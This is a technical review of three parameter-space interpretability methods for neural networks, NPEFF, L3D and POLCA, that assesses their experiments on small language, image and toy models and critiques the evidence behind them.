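It is less clear what the themes are evidence of, because many top examples are nearly copies of each other. The top examples for one YAT component are largely questions about what a black hole is, and those for one CLINC150 component are slightly different requests to put a stop on a bank account. Two inputs with nearly the same wording will have similar Fisher matrices in almost any model, so a method that only grouped sentences by wording would probably also do well with human raters. Matena and Raffel didn't collect ratings for such a method or for the other methods.

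### Components that follow the labels but not the predictions

The main comparison uses an automatic measure based on each component's top 16 examples. A component is "prediction-tuned" if the model gives the same answer on all 16, and "label-only" if all 16 have the same correct answer but the model's answers differ.

Matena and Raffel take label-only components as the clearest single sign of polygenic factors. If every prediction had a single cause, all the examples that strongly use one component should get the same prediction, and every component would be prediction-tuned. But a component might reflect words that push the model toward "negative", and on some reviews a general leaning toward "positive" might outweigh that push. The correct label could then be "negative" for all 16 reviews while the predictions are mixed. NPEFF never uses the correct labels, so it is hard to explain why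 they agree unless the component has something to do with the task.

The table gives the percentage of components of each kind. TriviaQA has no fixed set of labels, so its components can only be prediction-tuned.

| Task and kind of component | NPEFF | G-NPEFF | Gradient clustering | Sparse autoencoder | SVD-G | SVD-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, label-only | 15.0 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 0.98 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
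| YAT, label-only | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CLINC150, label-only | 20.5 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| SST2, prediction-tuned | 69.1 | 69.5 | 100.0 | 10.2 | 19.9 | 11.3 |
| YAT, prediction-tuned | 35.7 | 94.7 | 99.9 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| CLINC150, prediction-tuned | 22.9 | 87.1 | 96.9 | 3.5 | 9.4 | 0.4 |
| TriviaQA, prediction-tuned | 27.4 | 85.7 | 75.5 | 2.1 | 5.6 | 0.2 |

NPEFF has the most label-only components on all three labelled tasks. Its lead over G-NPEFF on SST2 is not meaningful, because the two variants are equivalent on a task with two answers. On CLINC150 the difference is very large, as one would expect if a single gradient misses most of what influences the other 150 answers. The YAT result is weaker because the counts are small. NPEFF's 1.9% is at most 39 of 2,048 components, and the sparse autoencoder's 1.0% is at most 20.

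Matena and Raffel designed this measure themselves, which matters because it has some awkward properties. A model that never made mistakes would have no label-only components, however many factors influenced its predictions. SmolLM2 gets only 63.8% of SST2 right without solved examples in its prompt, so its predictions often differ from the labels. Near-copies are also a problem. Requests to stop a bank account all have the same correct label, so if the model answers some of them wrongly, a component that merely collected similar requests would count as label-only. Finally, a real factor may not match any label. A sparse autoencoder feature for "mentions the film's running time" would fail both criteria even if the model used it constantly.

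### Nudging the model along a component

The perturbation test is more direct, since it changes the model. Matena and Raffel took a component's direction, removed its overlap with most of the other components, and used compressed sensing to turn it into a change to the weights. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved, in KL divergence. The KL ratio is the average over the component's top 16 examples divided by the average over random examples. They tried each direction with both signs and kept the higher ratio.

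| Method | SST2 | YAT | CLINC150 | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 16.5 | 22.0 | 12.5 | 45.1 |
| G-NPEFF | 16.9 | 25.5 | 15.5 | 51.1 |
| Gradient clustering | 3.79 | 14.2 | 10.4 | 33.0 |
| SVD-G | 5.55 | 4.48 | 2.34 | 3.95 |

These are geometric means over 128 components per task, or 32 for CLINC150. On TriviaQA, a nudge along a typical NPEFF component changed the predictions on its top examples about 45 times as much as on random ones. The top examples had slightly smaller Fisher matrices on average than the random ones, so the difference wasn't just because their predictions were easier to change in general.

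A ratio above 1 is partly expected, because a component's top examples are, more or less by definition, the ones whose Fisher matrices are large along its direction, and the Fisher matrix predicts the KL divergence for small steps. The test does show that the prediction holds despite the approximations, including compressed sensing, and for steps big enough to disrupt the model. This shows that the components are causally relevant to their examples. It doesn't establish what the model computes with the perturbed weights, and Matena and Raffel say it doesn't prove that the model implements a particular algorithm. A harder test would compare the top examples with similar sentences that have low coefficients, instead of with random examples.

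G-NPEFF scores higher than NPEFF on every task, which weakens the case that the full Fisher matrix is worth computing. Matena and Raffel suggest that G-NPEFF mostly finds factors behind the top answer, which tend to dominate the prediction, so disturbing them does more damage. This seems plausible, but the lead may not be real. When they repeated NPEFF on CLINC150 with five random seeds, the KL ratio ranged from 9.4 to 21.6, a range that includes both G-NPEFF's 15.5 and gradient clustering's 10.4. On GPT-2 Medium, however, NPEFF did better than G-NPEFF on YAT (34.4 against 30.6).

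So there is no good evidence that the full matrix makes nudges more or less selective. The argument for using it is based on the label-only components, where the difference on CLINC150 (20.5% against 1.8%) is much bigger than the variation between seeds. The most informative experiment would have been to nudge the model along just those components and see whether probability moved toward or away from the shared label, but Matena and Raffel don't break down their results this way. G-NPEFF looks like the better choice for someone who only wants to know what drives the model's top answer, and Matena and Raffel give similar advice.

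### In-context learning

In-context learning is the improvement a language model shows when its prompt includes solved examples. SmolLM2's accuracy on the SST2 sentiment task rises from 63.8% to 91.6% with the best of 50 random sets of six examples. The examples might teach the model something new about sentiment or only help it apply what it already knows.

Matena and Raffel tested the second possibility by building a classifier from the components found without solved examples. They labeled a component "positive" or "negative" if at least 12 of its top 16 reviews had that label, and ignored it otherwise. To classify a review, they added up its coefficients for each label and chose the label with the larger total. The classifier was 88.7% accurate, close to the model's accuracy with six examples, and it agreed with the six-example model on 89.0% of reviews. With components from other methods,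 accuracy was 88.6% for G-NPEFF, 84.8% for gradient clustering, 65.3% for SVD-G and 44.2% for SVD-A. They concluded that much of the gain from solved examples comes from adapting to how the task is presented.

The conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Assigning the components required the correct labels of up to 8,192 reviews, so the classifier drew on far more labeled data than six examples provide. The experiment shows that the Fisher matrices contain information about sentiment before the model sees any examples, but not whether the model uses that information when it does see them.

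The classifiers' accuracy also accounts for most of the 89.0% agreement, since two classifiers this accurate would agree on about 82% of reviews even if their mistakes were unrelated. The 89.0% figure implies that both are wrong on about 4.4% of reviews, compared with about 1% if their mistakes were unrelated. This overlap could mean that they work in similar ways, or just that some reviews are hard.

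Activation methods have produced more direct evidence on this topic, by intervening on the model instead of building a separate classifier. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) identified sparse autoencoder features that encode which task the model should carry out, and showed that the features' vectors can induce the task without any solved examples. This result fits the idea that the prompt selects an ability the model already has.

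### Stability and the choice of settings

The random projection seems to degrade the results only slightly. On SST2, shortening each row to 1,024 entries gave about the same tuning percentages as shortening it to 65,536. Even with 128 entries, the prediction-tuned share fell only from around 70% to 65.4%.

Stopping the algorithm early can change the components it finds even when the loss is almost the same. The CLINC150 run that stopped after 110 steps had nearly as low a loss as the full run, but only 10.0% of its components were label-only, compared with 21.3% in the full run. Matena and Raffel think the algorithm learns the dominant factors first because they account for more of the loss. If so, stopping early is most likely to miss the polygenic factors that motivate NPEFF.

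No number of components is obviously right. Matena and Raffel fitted directions on half the data and measured the squared reconstruction error on the other half. Since every Fisher matrix has norm 1, the error is the share of the matrix's squared norm that the components fail to reconstruct.

| Components | SST2: error | SST2: label-only | CLINC150: error | CLINC150: label-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
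| 32 | 0.54 | 18.8% | 0.63 | 0.0% |
| 512 | 0.40 | 15.6% | 0.46 | 13.7% |
| 2,048 | 0.36 | 14.1% | 0.39 | 8.0% |

Even 2,048 components miss more than a third of a typical matrix. The missing part might be specific to single examples and of no interest, or it might contain rare mechanisms that the factorisation had too few components to represent. The error alone isn't enough to tell which. Either way, a list of NPEFF components is an incomplete account of what the predictions depend on.

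Adding components also tends to split the existing ones into narrower versions. Matena and Raffel matched each component in a larger decomposition to the most similar component in a smaller one. On SST2, 85.9% of the narrower components matched to a prediction-tuned broad component were tuned to the same answer. On CLINC150, 47.1% were, perhaps because some of the broad components covered several answers. The three components for questions about favourite things may be a split of this kind. If the number of mechanisms depends on a setting the researcher chooses, it is hard to treat any one decomposition as the network's own division into parts.

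Different random seeds gave nearly the same percentages of tuned components, but the components themselves differed somewhat. With 512 components, the average similarity between matched directions was 0.85 on SST2 and 0.91 on CLINC150. For the coefficients, it was 0.61 on SST2 and 0.81 on CLINC150. The SST2 coefficient similarity rose to 0.83 with only 32 components, which suggests that a two-answer task doesn't have 512 clearly separate factors.

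The tuning results also held on other models. On the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, 20.9% of NPEFF's components were label-only on SST2 and 1.4% on YAT. On GPT-2 Medium, the figures were 16.0% and 4.3%, and Gemini found a theme in 92% of the YAT components. NPEFF's KL ratios on GPT-2 Medium were 37.0 on SST2 and 34.4 on YAT, both higher than on the small SmolLM2. All of these models are small by current standards.

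### The comparison with sparse autoencoders

Gradient clustering is a fair comparison for NPEFF because it starts from similar information. The sparse autoencoder was at a disadvantage because it received only one activation vector from the end of the network, while a Fisher matrix reflects weights throughout. Features that the model computed earlier, or at other tokens, may no longer be visible in that vector.

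The autoencoder was also unusually small. On SST2 and CLINC150 it had 512 features, fewer than the activations' 960 dimensions and so too few to represent superposition. The comparison gave every method the same number of components, which removes most of the autoencoder's advantage.

The perturbation test excludes the activation methods because they have no direct equivalent of a change to the weights. But a researcher could shift an activation along a feature's direction and compute the same KL ratio. The results show that NPEFF separates polygenic factors better than gradient clustering does, at least by the label-only measure. Without the comparison to activation methods, we can't conclude that parameters are a better place than activations to look for features.

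### Later work

Chrisman and colleagues name NPEFF as one of two existing methods for a problem similar to theirs, but they decompose gradients instead of Fisher matrices. Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, also decomposes gradients, taken from 5,000 training examples for a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. The gradients cover only 2.2 million extra weights that Rosser added for fine-tuning. Rosser rescales them using an approximation to the average Fisher matrix, so that directions of high curvature don't dominate, and then uses a sparse decomposition to find 500 shared directions.

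Rosser used these directions to steer the model as well as disrupt it. Moving the weights along one direction raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and moving them the opposite way removed the lists entirely. This is encouraging for G-NPEFF's approach, because Rosser needed only one gradient per example. However, Rosser chose five directions to test, and most of the 500 look like noise. The top examples' gradients had an average cosine similarity above 0.1 for only 43 directions.

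Experiments on networks with known mechanisms also give reason for caution. Some methods cut a network's weights into small pieces, and Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* compared ways of grouping those pieces into mechanisms. Mayner expected a Fisher-based similarity to work best, but on 20 small networks it scored −0.01, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Grouping the pieces by which inputs need them scored 0.99. The Fisher similarity did better on 27 artificial test cases, scoring 0.36, while the other approach had no useful signal there.

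In Mayner's constructed examples, the Fisher similarity did badly when mechanisms with independent triggers had the same effect on the output. NPEFF could fail in the same way, but the examples don't test it, because NPEFF factors whole Fisher matrices and also estimates which inputs use each component.

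## Decomposing gradients between pairs of outputs: L3D

Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D) also looks for parameter directions that many inputs share, but it uses gradients instead of Fisher matrices. To avoid relying on labels, Chrisman and colleagues measure how a change to the weights would move the model's output on one input toward or away from its output on another. They call the resulting directions subnetworks, which play the same role as NPEFF's components.

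A large network can usually reach nearly the same loss with many different weight settings, so many directions in weight space are flat over the whole training set. Chrisman and colleagues expect any subset of the data to have additional flat directions. A mechanism would then be a direction that is flat for most inputs but not for the few that use it.

### Why the method needs a second output

The divergence between a prediction and itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so its gradient is zero too. NPEFF gets around this by using second-order information. L3D keeps the first derivative and measures the divergence from a different output. For an input x and a reference output y, it computes

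g = ∇D(f(x, θ), y)

where f(x, θ) is the model's output, D is the divergence, and the derivatives are with respect to the weights at their trained values. The reference y stays fixed. D is a normalised squared error for the toy models, whose outputs are ordinary numbers, and the KL divergence for models that output probabilities.

Without the normalisation, the squared error gives

g = 2Jᵀ(f(x, θ) − y)

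where J is the Jacobian of the outputs. A weight therefore has a nonzero entry only if it affects the output on x, and only if that effect changes the distance to y.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, both equal to 1, and two outputs, w₁x₁ and w₂x₂. On the input (0.8, 0), the output is (0.8, 0). If the reference comes from the input (0, 0.6), the gradient is (1.28, 0), which correctly shows that the model uses only w₁ on (0.8, 0). If the reference comes from (0.8, 0.6), the gradient is zero, because the outputs differ only in the second number, which w₂ can't change when x₂ is 0. Because the gradient can miss a mechanism when there is only one reference, Chrisman and colleagues measure how much a component matters for an input by averaging the size of its coefficient over several references.

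They considered three kinds of reference. A uniform output, with the same value in every position, ignores what the model normally outputs and would favour components that affect unusually high or low values. The mean output reflects the data, but the model may never produce anything like it. If half the outputs are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), the mean is (0.5, 0.5), which hides that exactly one position is active at a time. They settled on the output for a randomly chosen input, which always comes from the model's real distribution but adds noise that could slow training.

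They chose it mainly on principle. They didn't compare the three rigorously, and all of them gave reasonable results on toy models in early prototypes. But toy models are a weak test. The first has five features and a sparsity setting of 0.05. If that means each feature is active in 5% of inputs, about 77% of inputs have no active features, so a random reference is usually close to zero, and so is the mean.

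The squared-error gradient is also linear in y, so its average over many references equals the gradient for the mean output. Random references matter only because L3D decomposes each pair separately. The choice of reference could matter more in a language model, where outputs vary much more.

Researchers could also choose the pairs deliberately. Chrisman and colleagues suggest using pairs that isolate a behaviour of interest, or comparing the outputs of two models on the same input, but they didn't try either.

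### How L3D learns its components

L3D is similar to a sparse autoencoder that takes gradients as its input. An encoder matrix V_in turns each gradient into one coefficient per component:

c = V_in g

L3D then sets most of the coefficients to zero and rebuilds the gradient from the rest with a decoder matrix V_out. Each column of V_out is a component. Training adjusts both matrices to minimise

‖g − V_out c*‖ / ‖g‖

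where c* contains the coefficients that L3D kept. After each update, L3D rescales the columns of V_out to length 1.

The encoder and decoder need different directions because components can overlap. Suppose two components point along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and a gradient equals the second one. Its inner product with the first is 0.6, even though the first component is absent. An encoder row of (1, −0.75) correctly gives 0 for this gradient, and it still gives 1 for a gradient equal to the first component.

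L3D uses batch top-k, which ranks all the coefficients in a batch by magnitude, across every input and component, and keeps the top fraction k. Chrisman and colleagues always set k to 0.1. With a batch of 32 inputs and five components there are 160 coefficients, so L3D keeps 16, an average of half a component per input. With 100 components the average is ten. Because the ranking uses the raw coefficients, inputs with large gradients tend to keep more components than others.

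L3D's coefficients can be negative, unlike NPEFF's. The sign of a component is arbitrary, since reversing the signs of both its encoder row and its decoder column leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

Storing full components would take a lot of memory. With 100 components, V_in and V_out together would have 200 times as many entries as the part of the network under study. Chrisman and colleagues reduce this with a Tucker decomposition, which writes a large array of numbers as a small core array multiplied by one thin matrix per dimension. For a weight matrix, each component has the form

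U₁GU₂ᵀ

where G is the small core. A matrix with 250 rows and 250 columns has 62,500 entries. With a 25 × 25 core, the Tucker form needs 625 numbers for the core and 12,500 for the two thin matrices, about a fifth as many.

An L3D component has a separate array for each weight matrix, so it can span several matrices, and it can have a rank above 1 in each. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) identify the higher rank as one difference between L3D and the parameter decomposition method they use. L3D also differs in reconstructing gradients instead of weights, so its training objective doesn't require the components to add up to the network's weights or account for the whole network.

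### Four toy models

Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on small networks designed so that each input needs only a few of the network's computations.

| Toy model | What it computes | Components | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Copies 5 inputs through 2 hidden dimensions | 5, rank 1 | 19% |
| Circuit superposition | Ten weighted sums of 10 inputs, through 5 hidden dimensions | 10, rank 1 | 6.4% |
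| Correlated groups | Weighted sums of 30 inputs that are active in groups of five | 8, several ranks | Similar for ranks 1 and 5 |
| Squaring | Squares each of 5 inputs, using four hidden layers | 5, rank 2 | 32% |

The error is the loss defined above, which is a ratio of lengths. It isn't directly comparable to NPEFF's reconstruction errors, which use squared lengths. By the formula as written, a 19% error means about 4% of the squared length is unexplained.

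In the first model, each component corresponded to storing and reading back one input. Within the encoding weights, the components were almost parallel to the network's own embeddings. Chrisman and colleagues attribute the error to interference when several features are active together, and expect it to shrink in larger networks, which have more room for nearly perpendicular directions.

This first test is easier than it looks because each weight belongs to only one input's computation. The features overlap in activation space, but the mechanisms don't overlap in parameter space. The second model calculates weighted sums of its inputs, with weights chosen at random between 0 and 3. Its mechanisms do overlap, because the parameters leading to any one output contain information about every input.

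L3D still found one component per input. Chrisman and colleagues estimated the coefficients in the sums by multiplying a component's weights along its strongest path through the network. The estimates matched the true values with an r² of 0.92. Each component has length 1, so the estimates are meaningful only up to a scale factor, and L3D recovered the pattern of the coefficients but not their absolute size. This is the best result in the paper because it compares the components with known values and the mechanisms overlap.

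The third model tests mechanisms that involve several dimensions. Its 30 inputs form six groups of five, and the inputs in each group are all active or inactive together, so the natural decomposition has six components of rank 5. Chrisman and colleagues gave L3D eight components. In the rank-3 version, six of them matched the groups, and L3D never selected the other two during the last pass through the data. Without spare components, training often got stuck at a poor solution.

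Surprisingly, rank-1 components rebuilt the gradients nearly as well as rank-5 components, probably because active inputs are always positive. For a single layer with weights A and a reference of zero, the gradient is 2Axxᵀ. If x contains five independent numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the average of xxᵀ has one eigenvalue of 1.33 and four of 0.08. The gradients for a group therefore mostly share one rank-1 direction that weights all five inputs equally. The experiment shows that L3D can identify which inputs belong together, but is only weak evidence that it can recover a mechanism that needs several dimensions. Inputs that could be positive or negative would have been a harder test.

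The fourth model squares its inputs and has four hidden layers of ten neurons with a smooth nonlinearity. Each of the five components corresponded to one square, but the error was 32%. Chrisman and colleagues attribute much of the error to the value of k, which allowed only half a component per input, and say k should probably have been at least 0.2.

They didn't rerun the experiment with a larger k. Half a component per input may often be enough, because an average input has only 0.25 active features if each feature is active in 5% of inputs. Another plausible cause is that the network is nonlinear, so the gradient for an input of 0.9 can point in a different direction from the gradient for −0.9, and one fixed component can't fit both. In a rank-1 version, the error fell as the number of components rose from three to 15, and each component still involved only one input. This fits both explanations,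 because with k fixed at 0.1, adding components also increases the number that L3D keeps per input.

### Moving the weights along one component

To check that the components affect the right inputs, Chrisman and colleagues changed the weights from θ to θ + δv, where v is a component and δ is the step size, and measured how much the outputs changed on 1,000 inputs.

In the superposition model, a step along one component mainly changed the output for the matching feature and slightly affected features that interfere with it. A large enough step switched the computation off completely. This is stronger evidence than the NPEFF experiments gave, because their perturbations disrupted predictions without showing what happened to a known computation.

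The squaring model is a better test of the method's main assumption. L3D gets all its information from gradients at the trained weights, so a component could look irrelevant to an input there but affect the model's output on that input further away. This hardly happened in the squaring model. Steps along one component changed the matching output a lot and the others only a little. Very large steps began to change the other outputs, but by much less than the matching one. When Chrisman and colleagues moved along two components at once, the two outputs changed mostly independently.

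This is encouraging, but the squares of five separate inputs are about as independent as computations can be. Gradients are more likely to mislead when either of two mechanisms can produce the output alone. Suppose an output is w₁x + w₂x, capped at 1, and x and both weights equal 1. The sum is 2, so the output is 1, and a small change to either weight doesn't affect it. Setting one weight to zero also leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. The network needs at least one of the weights on this input, but the gradient is zero for both, so L3D would miss them.

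Chrisman and colleagues list this dependence on local gradients among the method's fundamental challenges. But they note that other gradient-based methods work surprisingly well in large models, such as attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation. They suspect that these methods work because large models have more parameters than they need, which keeps the loss flat over wide regions. If so, a training method that packed mechanisms more tightly could make L3D fail.

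They also hope that random references will average out irregularities in the loss landscape. This can help only to a limited extent, because every gradient for a given input uses the same Jacobian, calculated at the same weights. The reference determines which output changes matter, so adding more references gives no information about how the Jacobian changes farther from those weights.

Two of L3D's three authors have since become more critical of gradients. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes gradient-based attributions as often poor approximations of what causes an output. Its criticism is of a different method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which splits up the weights themselves. The paper also objects that APD requires knowing in advance how many components an input uses. L3D's k creates a similar problem, as the squaring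 model suggests, although batch top-k sets only the average number used per input.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Sharkey gave the example of an apparently simple toy network. The team had a lot of trouble with it because APD's gradient-based attributions worked badly there, but they eventually succeeded.

### A language model and an image model

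Chrisman and colleagues also applied L3D to one block in each of two real models, using 100 components for each. They describe these results as mainly qualitative and say they used little computation or tuning.

The language model was TinyStories-8M, a transformer with about 8 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. L3D was trained on 10,000 texts of 16 tokens each to decompose one attention block, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. The main text lists this as block 7, but the appendix lists the parameters of layer 4. For the image model, the main text lists block 4 and the appendix lists block 7, so the two numbers were probably swapped in the main text. The appendix is more likely to be right because it gives the exact parameter names.

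The reconstruction error for the language model was 40%. To interpret a component, Chrisman and colleagues looked at the texts it affected most, and at the possible next tokens whose logits changed fastest as the weights moved along it. Their main table shows ten components that they openly call cherry-picked:

- Component 59 applies to texts that end in "Thank", where the obvious next word is "you". L3D used it on 2.3% of inputs.
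- Component 71 applies after phrases like "Lily and", where the story needs a second name.
- Component 21 applies where the next word is a place or an object, as in "They went to the".

The appendix has all 100 components, so readers can check how representative these are. Many of the others are just as easy to describe, but some aren't. The top texts for component 93 end in "the big p", "saw her", "misses Ben a", "the bugs and the" and "her purple p", which have no obvious connection.

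Some components also look like duplicates. Components 0 and 81 both apply to texts ending in "From that", where the likely next word is "day". Components 8, 63 and 65 all apply to texts ending in a form of "do", where the next word is "not". The block may contain several mechanisms for each phrase, or L3D may have split one mechanism into several components.

Tokens with almost no chance of appearing can rank highly in the lists of affected tokens, because Chrisman and colleagues ordered them by how fast their logits changed, without considering their probabilities. For "Thank", the lists contain "you" but also fragments such as "ptions" and "mats".

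Most of the clear components depend on the last word or two of the text. Sorting texts by their last two words would therefore produce many of the same groups, a concern that also applies to NPEFF's groups of near-identical questions. Chrisman and colleagues report no human ratings or comparisons with other methods that would help rule this out. They ran intervention experiments only on the toy models, so there is less evidence that the language model uses these components than there is for NPEFF's components.

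The image model was MobileNetV3-small, a compact classifier. The error was lower, at 23%, but 40% of the components were dead. Some of the rest responded to animal faces, colours, backgrounds or particular objects, but many were harder to interpret than the language model's. Chrisman and colleagues suspect that these components depend on shapes that aren't obvious from whole images, and suggest tracing them back to individual pixels.

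The choice of data may also have contributed. The images came from CIFAR-100 and are only 32 pixels wide, while the classifier's labels come from ImageNet, which has much larger images and different categories. The gradients may therefore reflect how the model handles unfamiliar images more than what it normally does.

### Mechanisms that serve every input

Chrisman and colleagues ask whether a decomposition should also include a circuit that supports every output, which they compare to scaffolding.

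The top-k rule doesn't prevent L3D from finding a universal mechanism, meaning one used on every input. With 100 components and an average of ten active per input, a component active on every input would take up only a tenth of the places the rule allows. In TinyStories-8M, however, the most frequently used component was active on 41% of inputs, and the next on 36%. Either this block has no universal mechanism, or it has one that L3D missed or divided among several components.

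The way L3D measures changes could make it miss one. If D is the KL divergence of the model's prediction p from the reference distribution r, the gradient is

g = Jᵀ(p − r)

Suppose two output distributions over three possible next words are p = (0.6, 0.4, 0) and r = (0.1, 0.9, 0). The difference is (0.5, −0.5, 0), so a weight that affects only the third logit has a gradient of zero. Similarly, a mechanism that keeps nonsense words improbable in every context hardly shows up in any gradient, because those words have almost no probability in either distribution. It hardly shows up in the Fisher matrix either, even though removing it could ruin every prediction.

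L3D's components can only be directions that move outputs within the range the model already produces. Chrisman and colleagues acknowledge that this definition of a circuit may be too narrow.

Sharkey discussed a related problem for APD in the AXRP interview. He said that a network trained on modular addition might use all its mechanisms on every input, in which case APD would return the original network. He was willing to accept this because such networks are unusual. A failure of L3D would be harder to notice, because its components don't have to add up to the original weights. It would still return as many components as the researcher asked for, even if the network had no separable parts.

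### Later work

Nobody seems to have published a larger test of L3D. Christensen and Smith mention it as a parallel line of work but extend a different method. Bushnaq and Sharkey have moved on to methods that remove components from the network instead of measuring gradients. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq and colleagues, cites L3D among earlier parameter decomposition methods but builds on the others.

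They do suggest returning to gradients later. Once researchers have a set of components, they could express each training update as a combination of strengthening, weakening or changing those components, plus anything new. This would reverse L3D's order by using the components to help explain the gradients.

Chrisman and colleagues proposed fine-tuning a model only along selected components, for example to reduce flattery or unwanted refusals. Rosser's Gradient Atoms is the closest anyone has come to testing this, although it uses ordinary training gradients without a reference output and doesn't cite L3D. Rosser found it generally easier to suppress a behaviour by steering than to strengthen it. Steering one way along one direction cut the share of replies that asked for missing information from 50% to 0%, but steering the opposite way raised it only to 55%.

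Rosser's results also depend heavily on the sparsity setting. With a weak penalty, a typical direction applied to about 2,500 of the 5,000 training documents, which mixed unrelated behaviours. A penalty ten times stronger reduced this to about 100, and one ten times stronger again set every coefficient to zero. L3D's experiments never varied k, so it isn't known how many of its components would still be found after a similar change.

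## Following the loss along Hessian eigenvectors during training: POLCA

Projection-oriented loss change allocation (POLCA) follows a network during training, whereas NPEFF and L3D analyze it afterward. POLCA groups examples by when the network gets better at them. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) uses it to look for skills that a model learns suddenly while its overall loss curve stays smooth.

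### Sudden learning under a smooth curve

A language model's loss occasionally drops abruptly, and researchers have linked some of these drops to new mechanisms, such as those for in-context learning. Kangaslahti and colleagues call such drops breakthroughs and argue that most of them are invisible, because the average loss declines smoothly if a model learns many skills, each suddenly but at a different time.

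Two papers give good evidence that this happens. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on 64 small logic tasks. The loss on each task fell sharply, but the fall in the weighted average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the typical fall on one task. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in language models with up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a single token tends to stay level, drop over a short interval and level off again.

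This supports POLCA's premise, but it also raises the question of why the loss on each token isn't enough. Kangaslahti and colleagues answer that many predictions are polygenic, meaning they depend on more than one skill, as Michaud and colleagues found. If a token depends on two skills, its loss may fall at two different times, and its loss curve then won't match those of tokens that need only one of them. Wang and colleagues fitted one main drop per token, so their results don't rule out smaller drops. Minniti and colleagues add that a sudden improvement on a task could reflect one reusable computation or several partial ones.

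### Loss change allocation

POLCA modifies a method from *LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) for showing which weights are responsible for a change in the loss. In one training step, each weight's share of the loss change is its entry in the gradient multiplied by the change in the weight. If the entry is −2 and the weight increases by 0.01, its share is −0.02, so it helped to lower the loss. The shares add up to approximately the total change in the loss. To keep the error below 1% over a whole training run, Lan and colleagues also calculated gradients partway through each step.

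They found that on an average step only 50–58% of the weights reduced the loss, and the rest increased it. They also point out an advantage over Fisher information. In a network with ReLU activations, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves the output unchanged but changes the Fisher matrix. A weight's share of the loss change stays the same, because its gradient halves when its movement doubles.

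POLCA calculates a share for each example instead of the whole dataset, and replaces single weights with parameter directions. If b is a direction of length 1, the first-order share of example x is

(b · ∇L(x)) × (b · Δθ)

where Δθ is the change in the weights between two checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model. Because POLCA takes its directions from the Hessian, it loses some of the advantage that Lan and colleagues describe. Rescaling the layers changes the Hessian's eigenvectors.

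### Choosing the directions

The choice of directions goes back to *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018). In a classifier with k classes, the Hessian typically has about k eigenvalues that are much larger than the rest. Gur-Ari and colleagues found that early in training the gradient moves almost entirely into the subspace spanned by the corresponding k eigenvectors, and that this subspace then changes slowly. They suggested that learning may happen mostly inside it. *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix* (2026) confirms that the subspace stabilises in standard training settings.

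Kangaslahti and colleagues build their set of directions as follows:

1. At the first checkpoint, take the top eigenvector of the Hessian of the average loss.
2. At each later checkpoint, project the Hessian onto the space perpendicular to all the directions found so far, and add the top eigenvector of the result.
3. At the end, drop every direction along which the mean loss rose over the whole of training, according to POLCA.

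The method allows several eigenvectors per checkpoint, but the experiments used one. Because of the projection, each direction after the first is the most sharply curved one that earlier checkpoints hadn't supplied, and it is usually not an exact eigenvector of the Hessian.

### The second-order term

Along a sharply curved direction, the gradient can change a lot between two checkpoints, which makes the first-order share inaccurate. POLCA therefore adds

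½ κ(x) m²

where m = b · Δθ is the movement along b and κ(x) is the curvature of example x's loss along b. Calculating κ(x) separately for every token would take too long, so Kangaslahti and colleagues estimate it from the curvature κ̄ of the average loss:

κ(x) ≈ κ̄ × (b · Δg(x)) / (b · Δḡ)

Δg(x) is the change in the example's gradient between the checkpoints, and Δḡ is the change in the average gradient. The paper's main text prints this ratio with losses in place of gradients. That must be a mistake, since a loss is a single number and has no component along b. The appendix derives the version with gradients.

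A gradient changes by roughly the curvature times the movement, so b · Δg(x) ≈ κ(x)m for the example and b · Δḡ ≈ κ̄m for the average. Dividing one by the other cancels m. The derivation assumes that b is an eigenvector of both Hessians, which Kangaslahti and colleagues say is unlikely for individual examples.

If the relation for the average holds exactly, κ̄ cancels too, and an example's share is m times the mean of its gradients along b at the two checkpoints. Once the directions are fixed, gradients alone would therefore give nearly the same result, so the Hessian matters mainly for choosing the directions.

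The following invented numbers show one step for one token and two directions.

| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Movement m | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Token's gradient, before and after | −0.5, −0.3 | −0.3, −0.4 |
| Average gradient, before and after | −0.2, −0.1 | 0.4, 0.2 |
| Curvature of the average loss | 0.5 | 2 |
| First-order share | −0.100 | 0.030 |
| Estimated curvature for the token | 1 | 1 |
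| Second-order term | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| Total share | −0.080 | 0.035 |

For direction 1, the estimated curvature is 0.5 × 0.2/0.1 = 1. The second-order term is ½ × 1 × 0.2² = 0.02, which reduces the token's improvement from 0.1 to 0.08. Movement along direction 2 lowers the average loss but raises the loss on this token, which cancels more than 40% of the improvement along direction 1. The token's loss therefore falls by only 0.045 in total.

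In practice the second-order term makes little difference. The curves with and without it had an average cosine similarity of 0.99987, assuming the two columns in the paper's table are swapped, as the text implies. Kangaslahti and colleagues also compared the estimated term with the true one and found a typical error of 0.145, which they consider small. But they don't give the typical size of the true term, so it is hard to tell whether the error is small.

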